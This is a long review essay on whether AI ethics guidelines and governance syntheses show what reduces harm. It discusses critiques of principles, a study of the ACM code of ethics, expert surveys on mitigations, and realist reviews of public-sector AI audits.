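In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Thilo Hagendorff compared 21 guidelines and asked whether they affect decisions about AI. He answered "No, most often not," and borrowed the sociologist Ulrich Beck's comparison of ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aircraft. He blames incentives. A company that breaks its own guideline risks little beyond its reputation, and by publishing one it can suggest to legislators that self-regulation is enough. Engineers have little training in ethics and little power to raise objections, while companies profit from speed.

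He also noticed that the most frequent principles, such as privacy and fairness, tend to be ones engineers can build tools for. Only one of the 21 guidelines discussed less visible problems such as poorly paid data labelling and energy use. If issuers favour problems that engineers can already address, the guidelines converge partly out of convenience, which is another reason not to treat a principle's frequency as a measure of its importance.

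Hagendorff's economic explanation is plausible but hard to test. He mentions that Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military AI project, after employees protested, but adds that fear of losing reputation may explain such cases too. If profit explains both ignoring ethics and following it, the theory needs to specify in advance when companies will do each.

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. "Sustainability" is meaningless in Munn's sense because even the oil and gas industry uses it to promote AI. Principles are isolated because engineers learn and work in places that mostly ignore ethics. They are toothless because nothing happens to a company that breaks them. The outside council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI work, for example, would have had no power to veto a project. Munn also cites interviews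 at five companies, in which every participant called ethics important and said their development work took no account of it.

Munn's most serious charge is that principles divert money and people from better uses, such as work on accuracy and auditing. This is hard to establish, because without the principles some companies and researchers might have done nothing.

Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, accept that the attack on motives may be right about some companies. They prefer to see a company as a set of groups with competing aims, and offer five explanations that don't require bad faith:

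- **Complex effects.** Many harms come from several systems acting together over time, while engineers tend to look for physical harm from one product.
- **Many hands.** Engineers answer for the product, managers for revenue, and ethicists often advise without real influence, so nobody is clearly responsible for the wider effects.
- **Different disciplines.** An engineer needs one measure of justice to put into a system, whereas a social scientist may recommend reforming the economy.
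- **Too many tools.** One review had already found 106 tools and methods, many without practical instructions or adequate tests.
- **Division of labour.** Staff who consider social effects often work apart from those who build the system, so they may ban something that engineers could have fixed.

The second and fifth explanations overlap, and Schiff and colleagues say that their list isn't exhaustive and that its items aren't mutually exclusive. They argue from earlier literature, not from a comparison of companies, so they can't show which cause matters most. A comparison could test the fifth explanation, for example. If separation causes the gap, companies with mixed teams should produce better systems than similar companies without them. Deng and colleagues' findings on poor training and uneven support are broadly consistent with these explanations but don't distinguish between the five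 causes.

"Principles to Practices for Responsible AI: Closing the Gap" proposes an impact assessment in which a company measures how a system affects people's well-being and revises the system in response. The proposal is modelled on an IEEE standard that Daniel Schiff and his co-authors helped develop. The paper criticises assessments that only predict effects, and asks developers of frameworks to publish evidence that their frameworks work, which most AI governance documents do not do.

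Lists of obstacles have the same weakness as lists of principles when they depend on how often writers mention an item. *Ethics of AI* (Khan, Badshah and colleagues, 2021) drew 15 obstacles from 27 studies and singled out lack of ethical knowledge and vague principles. If those are the main causes, companies should train engineers and write clearer rules. But *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) points out that the business, not its developers, makes some decisions, such as whether to develop a tool at all, so a well-trained engineer with a precise code of ethics may still be unable to stop a product.

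### In defence of principles

*In defense of ethical guidelines* (Lundgren 2023) is a reply to Munn. Lundgren agrees that some guidelines are bad but argues that others already contain the detail Munn says is missing. One European project, for example, placed more than 70 requirements under seven principles. Its requirement on trade-offs explains that accuracy may matter more than explainability in health care, while policing needs explanations to justify what officers do.

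Lundgren also thinks Munn expects too much of operationalisation, which means turning a principle into conditions people can check. A guideline has to make clear when a developer has met the condition, but it needn't contain a technical design. It can require the developer to choose a measure of fairness and disclose the choice. Vagueness in a high-level principle can even be useful, because some reasonable measures of fairness conflict mathematically and different settings may call for different choices.

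Lundgren answers that a lack of enforcement is not the guideline's fault. Companies certify many products themselves under the European CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU standards, and they could do something similar for AI guidelines. But CE marking operates within binding product law, so the comparison better supports Lundgren's claim that law can give guidelines force than the hope that companies will police themselves.

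Lundgren helped to write the project guideline that supplies most of these examples. The examples refute a claim that all guidelines are vague, though some of that guideline's requirements would be hard to check, such as one for a common culture that "strongly promotes ethical behavior". More important, Lundgren answers Munn's worry about ethics-washing partly by noting that guidelines frequently demand transparency and audits. This corrects Munn about what guidelines contain but doesn't show that companies respond to the demands.

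Elizabeth Seger concedes that principles are a poor source of detailed instructions, but defends them because they also shape professional culture. "Do no harm" gives a surgeon almost no guidance on a particular operation, but repeating it helps form a mindset. Doctors who believe in patient autonomy will explain the options properly before asking for consent, while those who think the doctor knows best will do the minimum the rules require. Written rules can't cover every decision, and staff may resent rules whose purpose they don't accept. Seger therefore wants both principles and binding rules, and agrees with Mittelstadt that principles alone aren't enough.

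Seger's argument explains how a vague principle could be useful without anyone translating it, a possibility Munn overlooks. For AI developers, though, it is still a hypothesis. Her main example is medicine, where principles changed alongside laws and institutions. Mittelstadt's first two contrasts also give reasons to expect a weaker effect in a field without a shared profession. Testing the hypothesis would require evidence on whether developers who absorb the principles follow rules better than those who don't.

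### An experiment on a code of ethics

Both sides need evidence on whether reading a code changes anything, and critics often cite one experiment. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which covers computing in general rather than AI specifically.

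McNamara and colleagues recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and paid a survey company to find 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told 34 students and 56 professionals, chosen at random, only that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the other 29 students and 49 professionals that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

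Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas, adapted from developers' posts on an online forum, recent scandals and an older study of business codes. In one, a developer could copy company files to a personal drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the office. Participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. There was no statistically significant difference on any dilemma between the answers of those who saw the code and those who didn't, among either students or professionals.

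#### What the null result shows

A null result can mean that a code has no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. If half of the people without the code would choose a given action, a simple comparison of groups this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 35 percentage points among students or 27 among professionals. With a correction for 11 tests, which McNamara and colleagues applied, the effect would have to be even larger. They acknowledge that more participants might have produced significant results.

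In the vignette about collecting user data, 15 of the 29 students who saw the code chose the second action, against 12 of 34 in the control group, a difference of 16 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to 41 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a small reverse effect to a very large positive one. Other vignettes left little room for improvement. In the one about company files, 32 of the 34 students in the control group already chose to stay at the office.

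The control group had also heard that ethics was central to the company, so the experiment tested a code against general encouragement rather than against no mention of ethics. A manager who already talks about ethics might reasonably conclude that handing out a code as well won't change people's answers much.

The answers also recorded only what participants said they would do. McNamara and colleagues chose a questionnaire partly because the software engineering researchers they interviewed in a pilot were reluctant to discuss their own dilemmas. Someone who refuses a manager before a deadline may lose a promotion, a risk that choosing the honest option on a form doesn't carry. If briefly reading a code doesn't change people's answers on a form, it probably won't change what they do under that pressure. But the experiment gives little information about a code that a company teaches for years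 and enforces.

#### The Volkswagen vignette

One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to detect an official test and pollute less during it. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterward had agreed to write such software. Students who didn't mention it were more likely to agree (p = .013), and the published counts imply that 12 of those 44 did. Among the professionals, 42 of 105 agreed, 21 in each group, but only one mentioned the scandal, so the same comparison wasn't possible.

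McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from notorious cases than from codes of ethics. This is worth testing, but their evidence is weak. They didn't control who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics. Students who recognised the story may also have guessed which answer the researchers would approve of.

#### How reviewers retold the experiment

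In a questionnaire about an imaginary company, McNamara and colleagues found no evidence that the ACM code had an effect, and they warned about their sample. Later papers stated the result more strongly and treated it as a finding about practice. Hagendorff wrote that the effectiveness of such codes is "almost zero", Khan and colleagues that the ACM code has "no impact", and Mittelstadt that it has little effect on day-to-day decisions. Munn wrote that developers "did not alter their established ways of working", although nobody had observed them at work. Thematic coding loses a qualification in the same way when it records "independent audit" as "audit".

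### Other evidence on codes

McNamara and colleagues list six earlier studies of simulated decisions, mostly in business, that found fewer unethical choices when a code was present. They also list two that found no significant effect, and they modeled their own study on one of these. Counting six against two would repeat the error of counting documents, since the studies differ in size and method and journals may prefer positive results. But the list shows that the ACM experiment isn't typical of the research on codes.

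Even sorting the studies by result is unreliable. McNamara and colleagues cite a 1996 article by Donald McCabe and others among the studies in which a code reduced unethical decisions. Mittelstadt cites the same article among studies that, like the ACM experiment, found little effect. Such a disagreement could arise if an article reported that codes help only under some conditions and reviewers had to classify it as finding either an effect or little effect.

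A statistical review from 2010 points to conditions of that kind. According to Mittelstadt, it found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that codes mattered only when companies built them into their culture and enforced them. This is better evidence than the ACM experiment because it combines many studies. It partly supports both sides, since Munn is right that an unenforced code does little and Seger is right that culture matters. But companies that enforce their codes probably also differ in other ways, such as whom they hire, so the code may explain only part of the difference in behaviour.

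Experiments on AI developers remain scarce. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, found only two controlled experiments, and called for researchers to evaluate measures inside real workflows over longer periods. For example, researchers could randomly choose which teams in a company receive a guideline with training and enforcement, then compare the systems those teams release. Coding agents make part of this easier. Researchers could give the same agent the same tasks with and without one of the ethics statements that Gao and Banyongrakkul found, and inspect the software it writes. That would test whether a written principle affects conduct rather than intentions, though only for the agent and not for the company.

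## Whether a review of recommendations can show what reduces harm

Many syntheses of AI governance documents end with a list of practices, such as audits and incident reports. Readers may take the list as advice on what reduces harm, but a company could adopt every practice on it and still make nobody safer, because the practices might not work.

### What a causal effect is

The causal effect of a measure is the difference between the outcome with the measure and the outcome without it, for the same people or organisations over the same period:

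effect = outcome with the measure − outcome without the measure

Suppose a company audits its hiring software and afterwards wrongly rejects 20 of every 1,000 applicants. If it would have wrongly rejected 24 without the audit, the audit prevented 4 wrongful rejections per 1,000 applicants. Researchers can only estimate the 24, which is the counterfactual.

Comparing the company with others is the obvious way to do this, but it can mislead. If companies without audits wrongly reject 30 applicants per 1,000, the visible gap is 10, which has two parts:

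20 − 30 = (20 − 24) + (24 − 30) = −4 − 6

The −4 is the effect of the audit. The −6 is selection bias, a difference that would have been there without the audits, perhaps because careful companies are more likely to commission them. Choosing at random which companies have audits removes this bias on average.

### The argument, premise by premise

A sceptic can now state the case against document synthesis exactly:

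1. The documents in a synthesis record recommendations.
2. Sorting recommendations adds no observations of outcomes.
3. A claim that a measure reduces harm needs a comparison between the outcome with the measure and the outcome without it.

It follows that the synthesis can't support a claim that a measure reduces harm.

The usual reply to the first premise is that documents may reflect evidence gathered elsewhere. An official who recommends incident reporting may have read studies of it in another industry, and an engineer who recommends a filter may have watched it stop attacks. A reader could then rely on their recommendations as a patient relies on a doctor's advice, without reading the trials behind it.

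A recommendation is stronger evidence that a measure works when drafters rarely recommend measures that don't. If half of all proposed measures work, and drafters recommend 90% of those and 30% of the others, a recommended measure has a 75% chance of working (0.45 ÷ 0.60). If drafters instead recommend 80% of the measures that don't work, the chance is only about 53% (0.45 ÷ 0.85), barely above the 50% chance for any proposed measure. Finding the real percentages would mean checking drafters' past advice against outcomes. The reply is therefore correct in principle, but applying it requires the same kind of data that the synthesis lacks.

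Some documents cite studies to support their recommendations, which is better than a recommendation alone. But to use that evidence, a reviewer has to extract each study, its comparison and its result, as reviews of outcomes do. If the coding form has no fields for these, the review will leave the evidence out.

The second premise is close to true by definition. Sorting can't measure the effect of audits, but it can prepare a causal question, because a single figure for that effect would mean little if some companies had outside inspections and others only checked themselves.

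The third premise is too strict, because people can know some effects without comparing groups. If a lender switches off a faulty system, it will make no more errors with that system. Nobody needs a trial to establish this, because the errors would obviously have continued otherwise. Background knowledge can replace a comparison when a measure works directly and people understand how.

Few governance measures are that direct. An audit reduces wrongful rejections only if the auditor finds a fault, the company agrees to fix it, the repair works, and staff don't undo it in the next version. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). A reviewer can list such steps from guidelines but can't learn from them how often each one succeeds.

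The corrected argument still shows that a review recording only recommendations can't by itself establish that most of the recommended measures reduce harm, but it gives no reason to think that they fail.

### A taxonomy of 831 mitigations

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on the AI Risk Repository, applied document synthesis to measures for reducing AI risk. They chose 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025, including a British government paper, a profile from the American standards agency NIST and a California bill. They extracted 831 mitigations and recorded an identifier, a name and a description for each. They tried several structures on the first four documents and revised the best one over three rounds, ending with four categories and 23 subcategories. They placed 815 mitigations (98%) in these categories.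 The other 16 included "avoiding hype" and "safety culture".

The 98% figure measures how well the categories cover the items. The team had adjusted the categories until most items fitted, so a high figure was likely, and it would have been just as high if none of the 831 measures worked. Saeri and colleagues state that the taxonomy doesn't evaluate the effectiveness or cost of mitigations, or how they interact. The database fields they describe don't include results, so a user can't tell which documents had evidence for their advice.

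Testing and auditing is the largest subcategory, with 127 mitigations from 12 documents, while staged deployment (releasing a system to a few users first) has eight. Saeri and colleagues warn that frequency doesn't necessarily reflect importance or adoption. Frequency also depends on how finely each document divides its advice. The NIST profile supplied 203 mitigations and the British paper 170, together 45% of the total, while the California bill supplied ten. The governor vetoed that bill, so its effects as law are unknown.

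Four of the 13 documents, which together supplied 71 mitigations, don't link any mitigation to a risk. Without a stated risk, a researcher doesn't know which outcome to measure. Seven documents make explicit links. One of them connects "implement AI alignment validation system" to the risk that an AI system pursues goals in conflict with human ones. This link identifies the outcome to measure, but it records only the validation system's purpose and doesn't show whether the system reduces the risk.

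#### The definition

Saeri and colleagues define a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk" and say that they extracted only items that met this definition. To apply it literally, they would have had to know that each of the 831 actions reduces a risk, which they say they didn't examine. In practice they must have used a looser test, such as whether a document presents the action as a way to reduce risk.

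The literal definition of a mitigation, an action that reduces risk, permits a bad argument. One could argue that mitigations reduce risk, that the taxonomy lists third-party audits as mitigations, and that third-party audits therefore reduce risk. But "mitigation" means "something that works" in the first step and "something that somebody proposed" in the second. Medicine has separate words for a treatment and a cure, and few people would assume that everything on a list of treatments cures the disease. Defining a mitigation as an action *intended* to reduce risk would solve the problem without changing any entry in the database.

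The taxonomy does help researchers prepare a test. Saeri and colleagues found that documents use "red teaming" and "risk management" to mean different actions, done by different people. Two researchers who each measured the effect of "red teaming" could therefore get opposite results that don't contradict each other, and the database lets them notice the difference in meaning before they start.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) sorts responses to real AI incidents, adding four categories and nine subcategories to the taxonomy. It covers what people did, not only what they recommended. But a response follows a harm, and incidents often subside for other reasons, such as bad publicity. Learning whether a response helped would require comparing the incident with similar ones that received a different response or none.

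### A framework made from 19 frameworks

Health care is a favourable case for document synthesis, because its researchers routinely measure outcomes. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026) searched eight databases, screened thousands of records, and found 19 frameworks for governing AI in hospitals and health services. Only six came from primary studies, and even those may not have measured effects on patients, since a primary study can consist of interviews.

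Two reviewers scored each framework from 1 to 7 on its topic, participants, methods, recommendations and implementability (whether people could put it into practice). Fourteen frameworks scored 3 or less on methods, mostly because their developers didn't fully describe how they had reviewed evidence and agreed on the contents. Seventeen scored 3 or less on implementability. Four of the six frameworks that came from primary studies also scored 3 or less on methods.

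Alami and colleagues converted each of the 19 frameworks' total scores into a percentage, (total − 5) ÷ 30, and labelled the seven in the top third "high quality", so the label is relative. One of the seven scored 7 for its topic and 7 for its participants, but 2 for methods and 1 for implementability, giving a total of 21, or 53%. Four of the seven scored 3 or less on methods. The scores measure how developers worked and how practical their advice is, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that patients did better.

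Alami and colleagues then sorted the contents of all 19 frameworks, including the weakest, into themes. They identified six critical processes, such as data governance, and four mechanisms, such as training. Eighteen frameworks included validation or evaluation. Only nine included integration (fitting AI into clinical work), which they also called critical, so they can't have judged importance by frequency alone. PRISMA, the standard reporting checklist for systematic reviews, has items on effect measures and the certainty of the evidence, but they marked these as not applicable because their review was qualitative.

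Alami and colleagues produce a new model that links the processes and mechanisms at organisational, local, national and international levels. They justify it by saying that no existing framework was comprehensive. But a more comprehensive framework isn't necessarily more effective, and a hospital with few staff might do better with three processes it can carry out than with six it can't. They say that the model isn't ready for decision-makers to implement, and that it needs expert validation, consultation, pilot testing and evaluation.

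Alami and colleagues also reported findings that could prevent harm to patients if someone acts on them. Fourteen frameworks covered data security, but only six covered data quality, and none of the six addressed it at national or international level. A health ministry that relied on one of those frameworks could protect its records well and still train a system on unrepresentative data.

Three frameworks recommend running a new AI tool on real clinical data while hiding its output from staff. The hospital can then measure the tool's accuracy and see how patients fare without it, which provides the missing baseline for estimating the tool's effect. A synthesis can point researchers to this method even when none of its sources reports the results of using it.

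### Asking experts

Researchers who lack outcome data often ask experts instead. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on whether 27 measures would effectively reduce four large-scale risks from models that can perform many tasks. The risks were disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public safety such as biological weapons, and discrimination. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would work, and 62% to 87% agreed that audits by outsiders before release would.

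Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to imagine each measure as a legal duty that companies fulfil properly under a capable regulator. Medical researchers call a treatment's effect under ideal conditions its efficacy, and its effect in ordinary use its effectiveness. A measure that depends on skilled regulators could do well in the survey but work poorly in a country without them. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may overestimate practical impact.

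The percentages also show how many experts agreed, not how much harm they expected a measure to prevent. All 76 could agree that a measure works while thinking it removes only a twentieth of the risk. Every expert rated measures against all four risks, so specialists in discrimination helped judge defences against biological weapons.

An earlier survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), asked 51 experts about 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. On average, 85.2% agreed that companies should adopt a given practice, and only one practice failed to win a majority. But someone might think a company should publish its governance structure because the public has a right to know, without expecting this to prevent any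 harm. The survey didn't ask for reasons, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that its abstract wording raised agreement. When experts endorse nearly everything on a list, their endorsement is weak evidence of which items work, as in the example of drafters who recommend 80% of measures that fail.

The two surveys aren't independent of each other or of the mitigation taxonomy. Uuk and colleagues cite Schuett's work as a source for about half of their 27 measures, and Saeri and colleagues included both surveys among their 13 documents. One team can therefore list a proposal, a second can report the percentage of experts who agree with it, and a third can record it as a mitigation, without any of them measuring its effect.

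The newest survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a causal question because it compares two scenarios. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's. The 272 participants estimated the severity of 24 risks up to 2030, first if organisations and governments continue as they are, and then if they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to address the risks. For each risk, they gave the probability of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

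| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The difference between the columns looks like a causal effect, but experts imagined the outcomes in both. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise belief, not real-world frequencies. They deliberately kept the second scenario vague, so different experts may have pictured different policies, and the survey can't show how much of the fall any of them would credit to audits. Calling the measures "cost-effective" implies that they work, as the definition of a mitigation does, so experts who accepted the description of the scenario had already accepted that the risk would fall.

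By 2030 the world will have followed at most one of the two paths, so at least one of the forecasts will remain untested.

Expert surveys are more useful for the reasons they collect. The experts in Uuk's survey wrote about 120 pages of comments. Some said that audits depend on independent auditors and standard methods, which don't yet exist, and one warned that too many incident reports could overwhelm the people who read them. A researcher could test such points, for example by varying who chooses the auditor.

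Ratings could also be better evidence if researchers first tested the raters, for instance by asking them to predict the results of completed but unpublished trials in AI governance. That would show how often experts endorse measures that fail. Uuk and colleagues call for data on incident rates and safety outcomes.

### Asking the public, with a model in between

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, object that expert assessments leave out the people AI affects. They studied three harms that generative AI might cause through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For each harm, members of the public had suggested measures against it, and a language model had written short stories about it, set about five years in the future.

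The procedure works in four steps:

1. A program picks a set of measures, such as labels on AI-written news.
2. A language model rewrites the stories as if those measures were in force.
3. A second use of a model scores the old and new stories for how severe the harm is and how many people it affects, imitating ratings from the public.
4. The fall in the scores counts as harm mitigation, and the program combines it with the measures' cost and popularity to choose the next sets to try.

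Political manipulation alone had 31 possible measures, and so more than two billion combinations, far too many for people to rate.

The weakness is in step 2. The model is given the measures in force and generates the changes to the story, so the fall in the scores reflects the model's assumptions about those measures. If it writes that labels made voters more careful, the harm score falls, even if real voters ignore labels. More raters or a better scoring model wouldn't correct this. Barnett and colleagues state that they measure perceived rather than actual harm mitigation, and offer the method as a cheap way to choose policies for proper evaluation, such as randomised trials.

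The scoring step has a smaller problem, which is that raters often disagreed. In the larger set of human ratings, which covered 234 stories with six or seven raters each, people barely agreed on how severe a harm was (reliability averaged 0.07). For the three harms in the study, 109 participants rated 18 stories, and having about 36 raters per story gives steadier averages. The model's severity scores correlated well with these averages (0.79), so the model can predict average opinion, although an average hides how much people disagree.

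A reader who sees a measure in an "optimal" set could also easily mistake its popularity for evidence that it works. The researchers ran the program with different combinations of weights for harm, cost and popularity. Across these runs, 69% of the final sets against political manipulation included a measure requiring technology companies to be transparent about data collection and use. This measure was the public's favourite, which probably helped it because most of the weightings rewarded popularity. Public support is a good reason to consider a policy, especially one that restricts the public, but it doesn't show that the policy stops manipulation.

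### Borrowing evidence from aviation and medicine

Several of Uuk's experts supported incident reporting by pointing to its success in aviation. This is a better argument than counting documents, because people in aviation have recorded accidents for decades. Its strength depends on whether reporting would work the same way for AI.

Pilots and airlines usually notice a near miss, investigators can often find its cause, and a regulator can order the same repair on every aircraft of that type. An applicant wrongly rejected by software may never know there was anything to report. Security breaches at AI companies are more like near misses in aviation, because staff can detect an intrusion and other companies can fix the same vulnerability.

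Aviation also didn't adopt reporting alone. Saeri and colleagues note in their Delphi study that safety-critical industries combine mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and a low public tolerance for risk, and that such mechanisms for AI are new or missing. If reports reduce accidents because regulators can ground aircraft, a reporting scheme without that power may achieve much less. We can't tell from a history of falling accident rates how much each measure contributed.

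Some plausible and widely recommended medical practices have turned out to be dangerous, such as laying babies on their front to sleep. This is a reason to test measures for AI before relying on them, but it doesn't favour any particular measure.

Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, compares AI governance to efforts to stop students dropping out of university. Paz argues that both fields are complex adaptive systems, in which people adjust to rules and small changes can have large effects. Students choose courses to satisfy regulations, and companies restructure their systems to stay outside a regulated category. Researchers therefore have good reason to look for side effects, such as risk moving from companies that regulators watch to companies they don't.

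The properties that Paz says education and AI governance share are very general and would also fit a housing market, so they don't show that a finding about students holds for AI companies. Paz also writes that risk-based regulation "systematically fails" in both fields, while conceding that AI governance largely lacks the long-term data that education has. The claim that a type of rule fails is causal, and it needs the same comparison as a claim that the rule works.

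## Reviews that look for outcomes

The sceptic's argument applies to reviews whose sources only make recommendations. Reviewers who combine studies that report results can learn something about effects, as the healthy-eating review shows. *Integrating qualitative research with trials in systematic reviews* (Thomas, Harden and colleagues, 2004) describes how that review used studies of children's views together with controlled trials.

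### Children's views beside trials

The reviewers found 33 trials of programmes to improve children's eating and judged 21 reliable enough to combine. On average, the programmes added about half a portion of fruit and vegetables to a child's day, but one added nearly two portions, while most added less than one. Nearly every trial tested a different programme, and the reviewers wrote that the average "seems to conceal more than it reveals". They could not explain the spread with categories chosen in advance, such as the quality, design and setting of the studies.

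The recommendations the reviewers had drawn from the children's views gave them other categories to try. Two of these recommendations were to play down health messages and to promote fruit and vegetables separately, since children didn't regard them as the same kind of food. The reviewers drew up a matrix that set each recommendation against the programmes in the trials, to see which programmes matched a recommendation, which recommendations nobody had properly tested, and whether matching programmes did better.

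No sound trial had promoted fruit and vegetables separately, so the matrix showed a gap in the research. Five good trials had played down health messages, and two of these measured how many vegetables children ate. They were the only trials in the comparison to raise vegetable consumption by more than 0.4 portions a day. The programmes that matched the children's views therefore did better on this measure, and grouping the trials this way explained much of the variation that the earlier categories had not.

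Thomas and colleagues call this an exercise in generating hypotheses because it involved so few trials. The idea of splitting the trials by health message came from the children, which makes it less likely that the reviewers chose a split to fit the results. But the reviewers had already pooled those results when they judged how much each programme emphasised health, and knowing which programmes had worked could have influenced them. Health messages were also not assigned to programmes at random, so the two successful programmes may have shared another advantage, such as better cooking sessions. A trial comparing one programme with and without health messages would separate these explanations.

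A history in the James Lind Library names this review as one of two that played a key role in bringing different types of evidence together for policy. Reviewers of AI governance documents could use the same matrix, with recommended measures on one side and evaluations on the other. Many cells would probably be empty for a taxonomy such as the one with 831 mitigations. A funder would learn more from those empty cells than from a ranking of mitigations by how often documents mention them.

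### How realist synthesis works

A school can't use an average gain of half a portion a day to choose between programmes. Reviewers who use realist synthesis, which Ray Pawson and colleagues set out in 2005, try to explain why a measure succeeds in one place and fails in another. They look for chains in which an intervention, introduced in a particular context, triggers a mechanism that leads to an outcome. The mechanism is usually how people respond, such as by taking a rule seriously or finding a way around it, and the context influences that response.

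Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, applied the method to public bodies. Their search in March 2024 returned 1,301 documents. They read 89 in full and kept 21, requiring each to be an empirical study of how a public organisation used AI. Nine of these came from Scandinavia. The subjects included welfare, immigration, education and public safety.

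Gagua and colleagues extracted passages about each of the four elements and sorted them by thematic analysis, much as other reviewers sort AI principles. But their material differed, because each of the 21 studies described something an organisation had done and what followed. They count 75 interventions: 12 policy or legal measures, 24 internal ones such as training and ethics boards, 16 that involved citizens or staff in decisions, and 22 technical ones. These add up to 74, but the 24 is probably a slip, since they give 25 internal measures elsewhere.

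### Real and symbolic compliance

Three of the studies covered audits, and the same measure led to different results.

| Element | Studies from Spain and the Netherlands | Study from Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Audit procedures | Audit procedures |
| Context | Stronger regulation and more capacity to carry out audits | A fragmented organisation |
| Mechanism | Staff anticipate the requirements and meet them | Staff go through the motions |
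| Outcome | More accountability and fairness, but also extra work or responsibility shifted elsewhere | More transparency to outsiders, but no real accountability |

Gagua and colleagues call the response in the Finnish study symbolic compliance. An organisation complies symbolically when it carries out a step, such as commissioning an audit, without changing how it builds or uses its AI systems. This may not break any rule, since a rule that requires an audit may not require anyone to act on the findings.

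In studies from Denmark, Britain and the Netherlands, impact assessments improved transparency and privacy protection while organisations were designing their systems, but these gains faded once the systems were in use because staff put documentation ahead of action. In Canada, a directive on automated decisions made government systems more transparent, but enforcement was weak and testing was biased. Australia had no comparable framework, and its government responded only after a public outcry over Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts.

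To explain these patterns, Gagua and colleagues argue that a measure works when an organisation builds it into everyday routines, with clear roles and someone to follow up. They draw on the sociological idea of decoupling, in which an organisation keeps a practice mainly because it looks legitimate. They expect decoupling to be strongest while a practice is new, especially if legal deadlines push organisations towards quick fixes. That suggests symbolic audits should become rarer as AI audits become normal, but they could also become more common, since a routine audit can turn into a formality. Researchers could find out by returning to the same organisations a few years later.

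#### How strong the evidence is

The contrast over audits rests on three case studies, only one of which shows symbolic compliance. The Finnish organisation must have differed from the Spanish and Dutch ones in many ways besides fragmentation, and any of these could explain the result. Gagua and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors may have affected both the interventions and the outcomes, and say they aim to offer plausible explanations, not definitive causal claims.

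The mechanisms are the least certain part. The original studies rarely stated them, so the reviewers often had to infer them, and sometimes they couldn't tell whether a passage described a mechanism or a context. Inference is normal in realist synthesis, but it creates a risk of circular reasoning. If a reviewer concludes that compliance was symbolic because an audit failed to make anyone accountable, "symbolic compliance" can't then explain that failure. To avoid this, reviewers could define the mechanism by earlier behaviour, such as whether managers assigned anyone to fix the faults an auditor found, and code it before reading about the results.

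The outcomes that Gagua and colleagues counted are also less informative than the word suggests, because most describe how an organisation worked, not what happened to the people it served. For example, someone can read a full explanation of a benefits system and still lose a benefit by mistake. The outcomes were grouped under accountability, transparency, fairness, privacy and public trust. The intended ones included 26 cases of transparency and 14 of accountability, and the unintended ones included 28 failures of accountability and 17 problems with fairness.

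The fairness cases come closer to describing harm. In one, quarterly expert checks made an employment service fairer. In another, officials estimated people's earnings by averaging, which overstated the income of casual workers. Gagua and colleagues attribute that case to a study of Canada, Poland and Finland, but it matches Robodebt, which a different study in their collection covers. Readers who want to use a case should therefore check the original study.

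The totals don't show that AI governance fails more often than it succeeds, because researchers may choose to study scandals for their lessons, and one study can supply several failures. Gagua and colleagues also didn't estimate what would have happened without each measure. They can show that the same measure doesn't always produce the same result, which casts doubt on a guideline that recommends "audits" without specifying who will act on the findings.

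### Tools that people can use and tools that work

Companies often try to put AI principles into practice with responsible-AI tools, such as checklists, workshop guides, templates for documenting data, and software that tests a model for bias. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviews how people have evaluated these tools. It distinguishes a tool's effectiveness from its usability, meaning how easily the intended users can apply it.

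One review began with a list of 243 tools compiled in late 2022. After removing tools that were unavailable, too abstract or too technical, the reviewers had 145, from which they chose 27 for variety. They then analysed 37 publications about those 27 tools. Most of the evaluations concerned usability, and only four publications discussed effectiveness directly. Two of these described early tests of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in pilot workshops.

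Evaluators usually relied on workshops, worked examples, surveys and interviews, often with few participants. They tended to watch one person use a tool alone, although teams build most AI systems. A developer might find it easy to document a dataset in a test session but then fail to persuade a manager to allow time for it. To make the tasks realistic, evaluators often used standard public datasets, including one from the 1994 US census. Some recruited students, and others only people from their own company.

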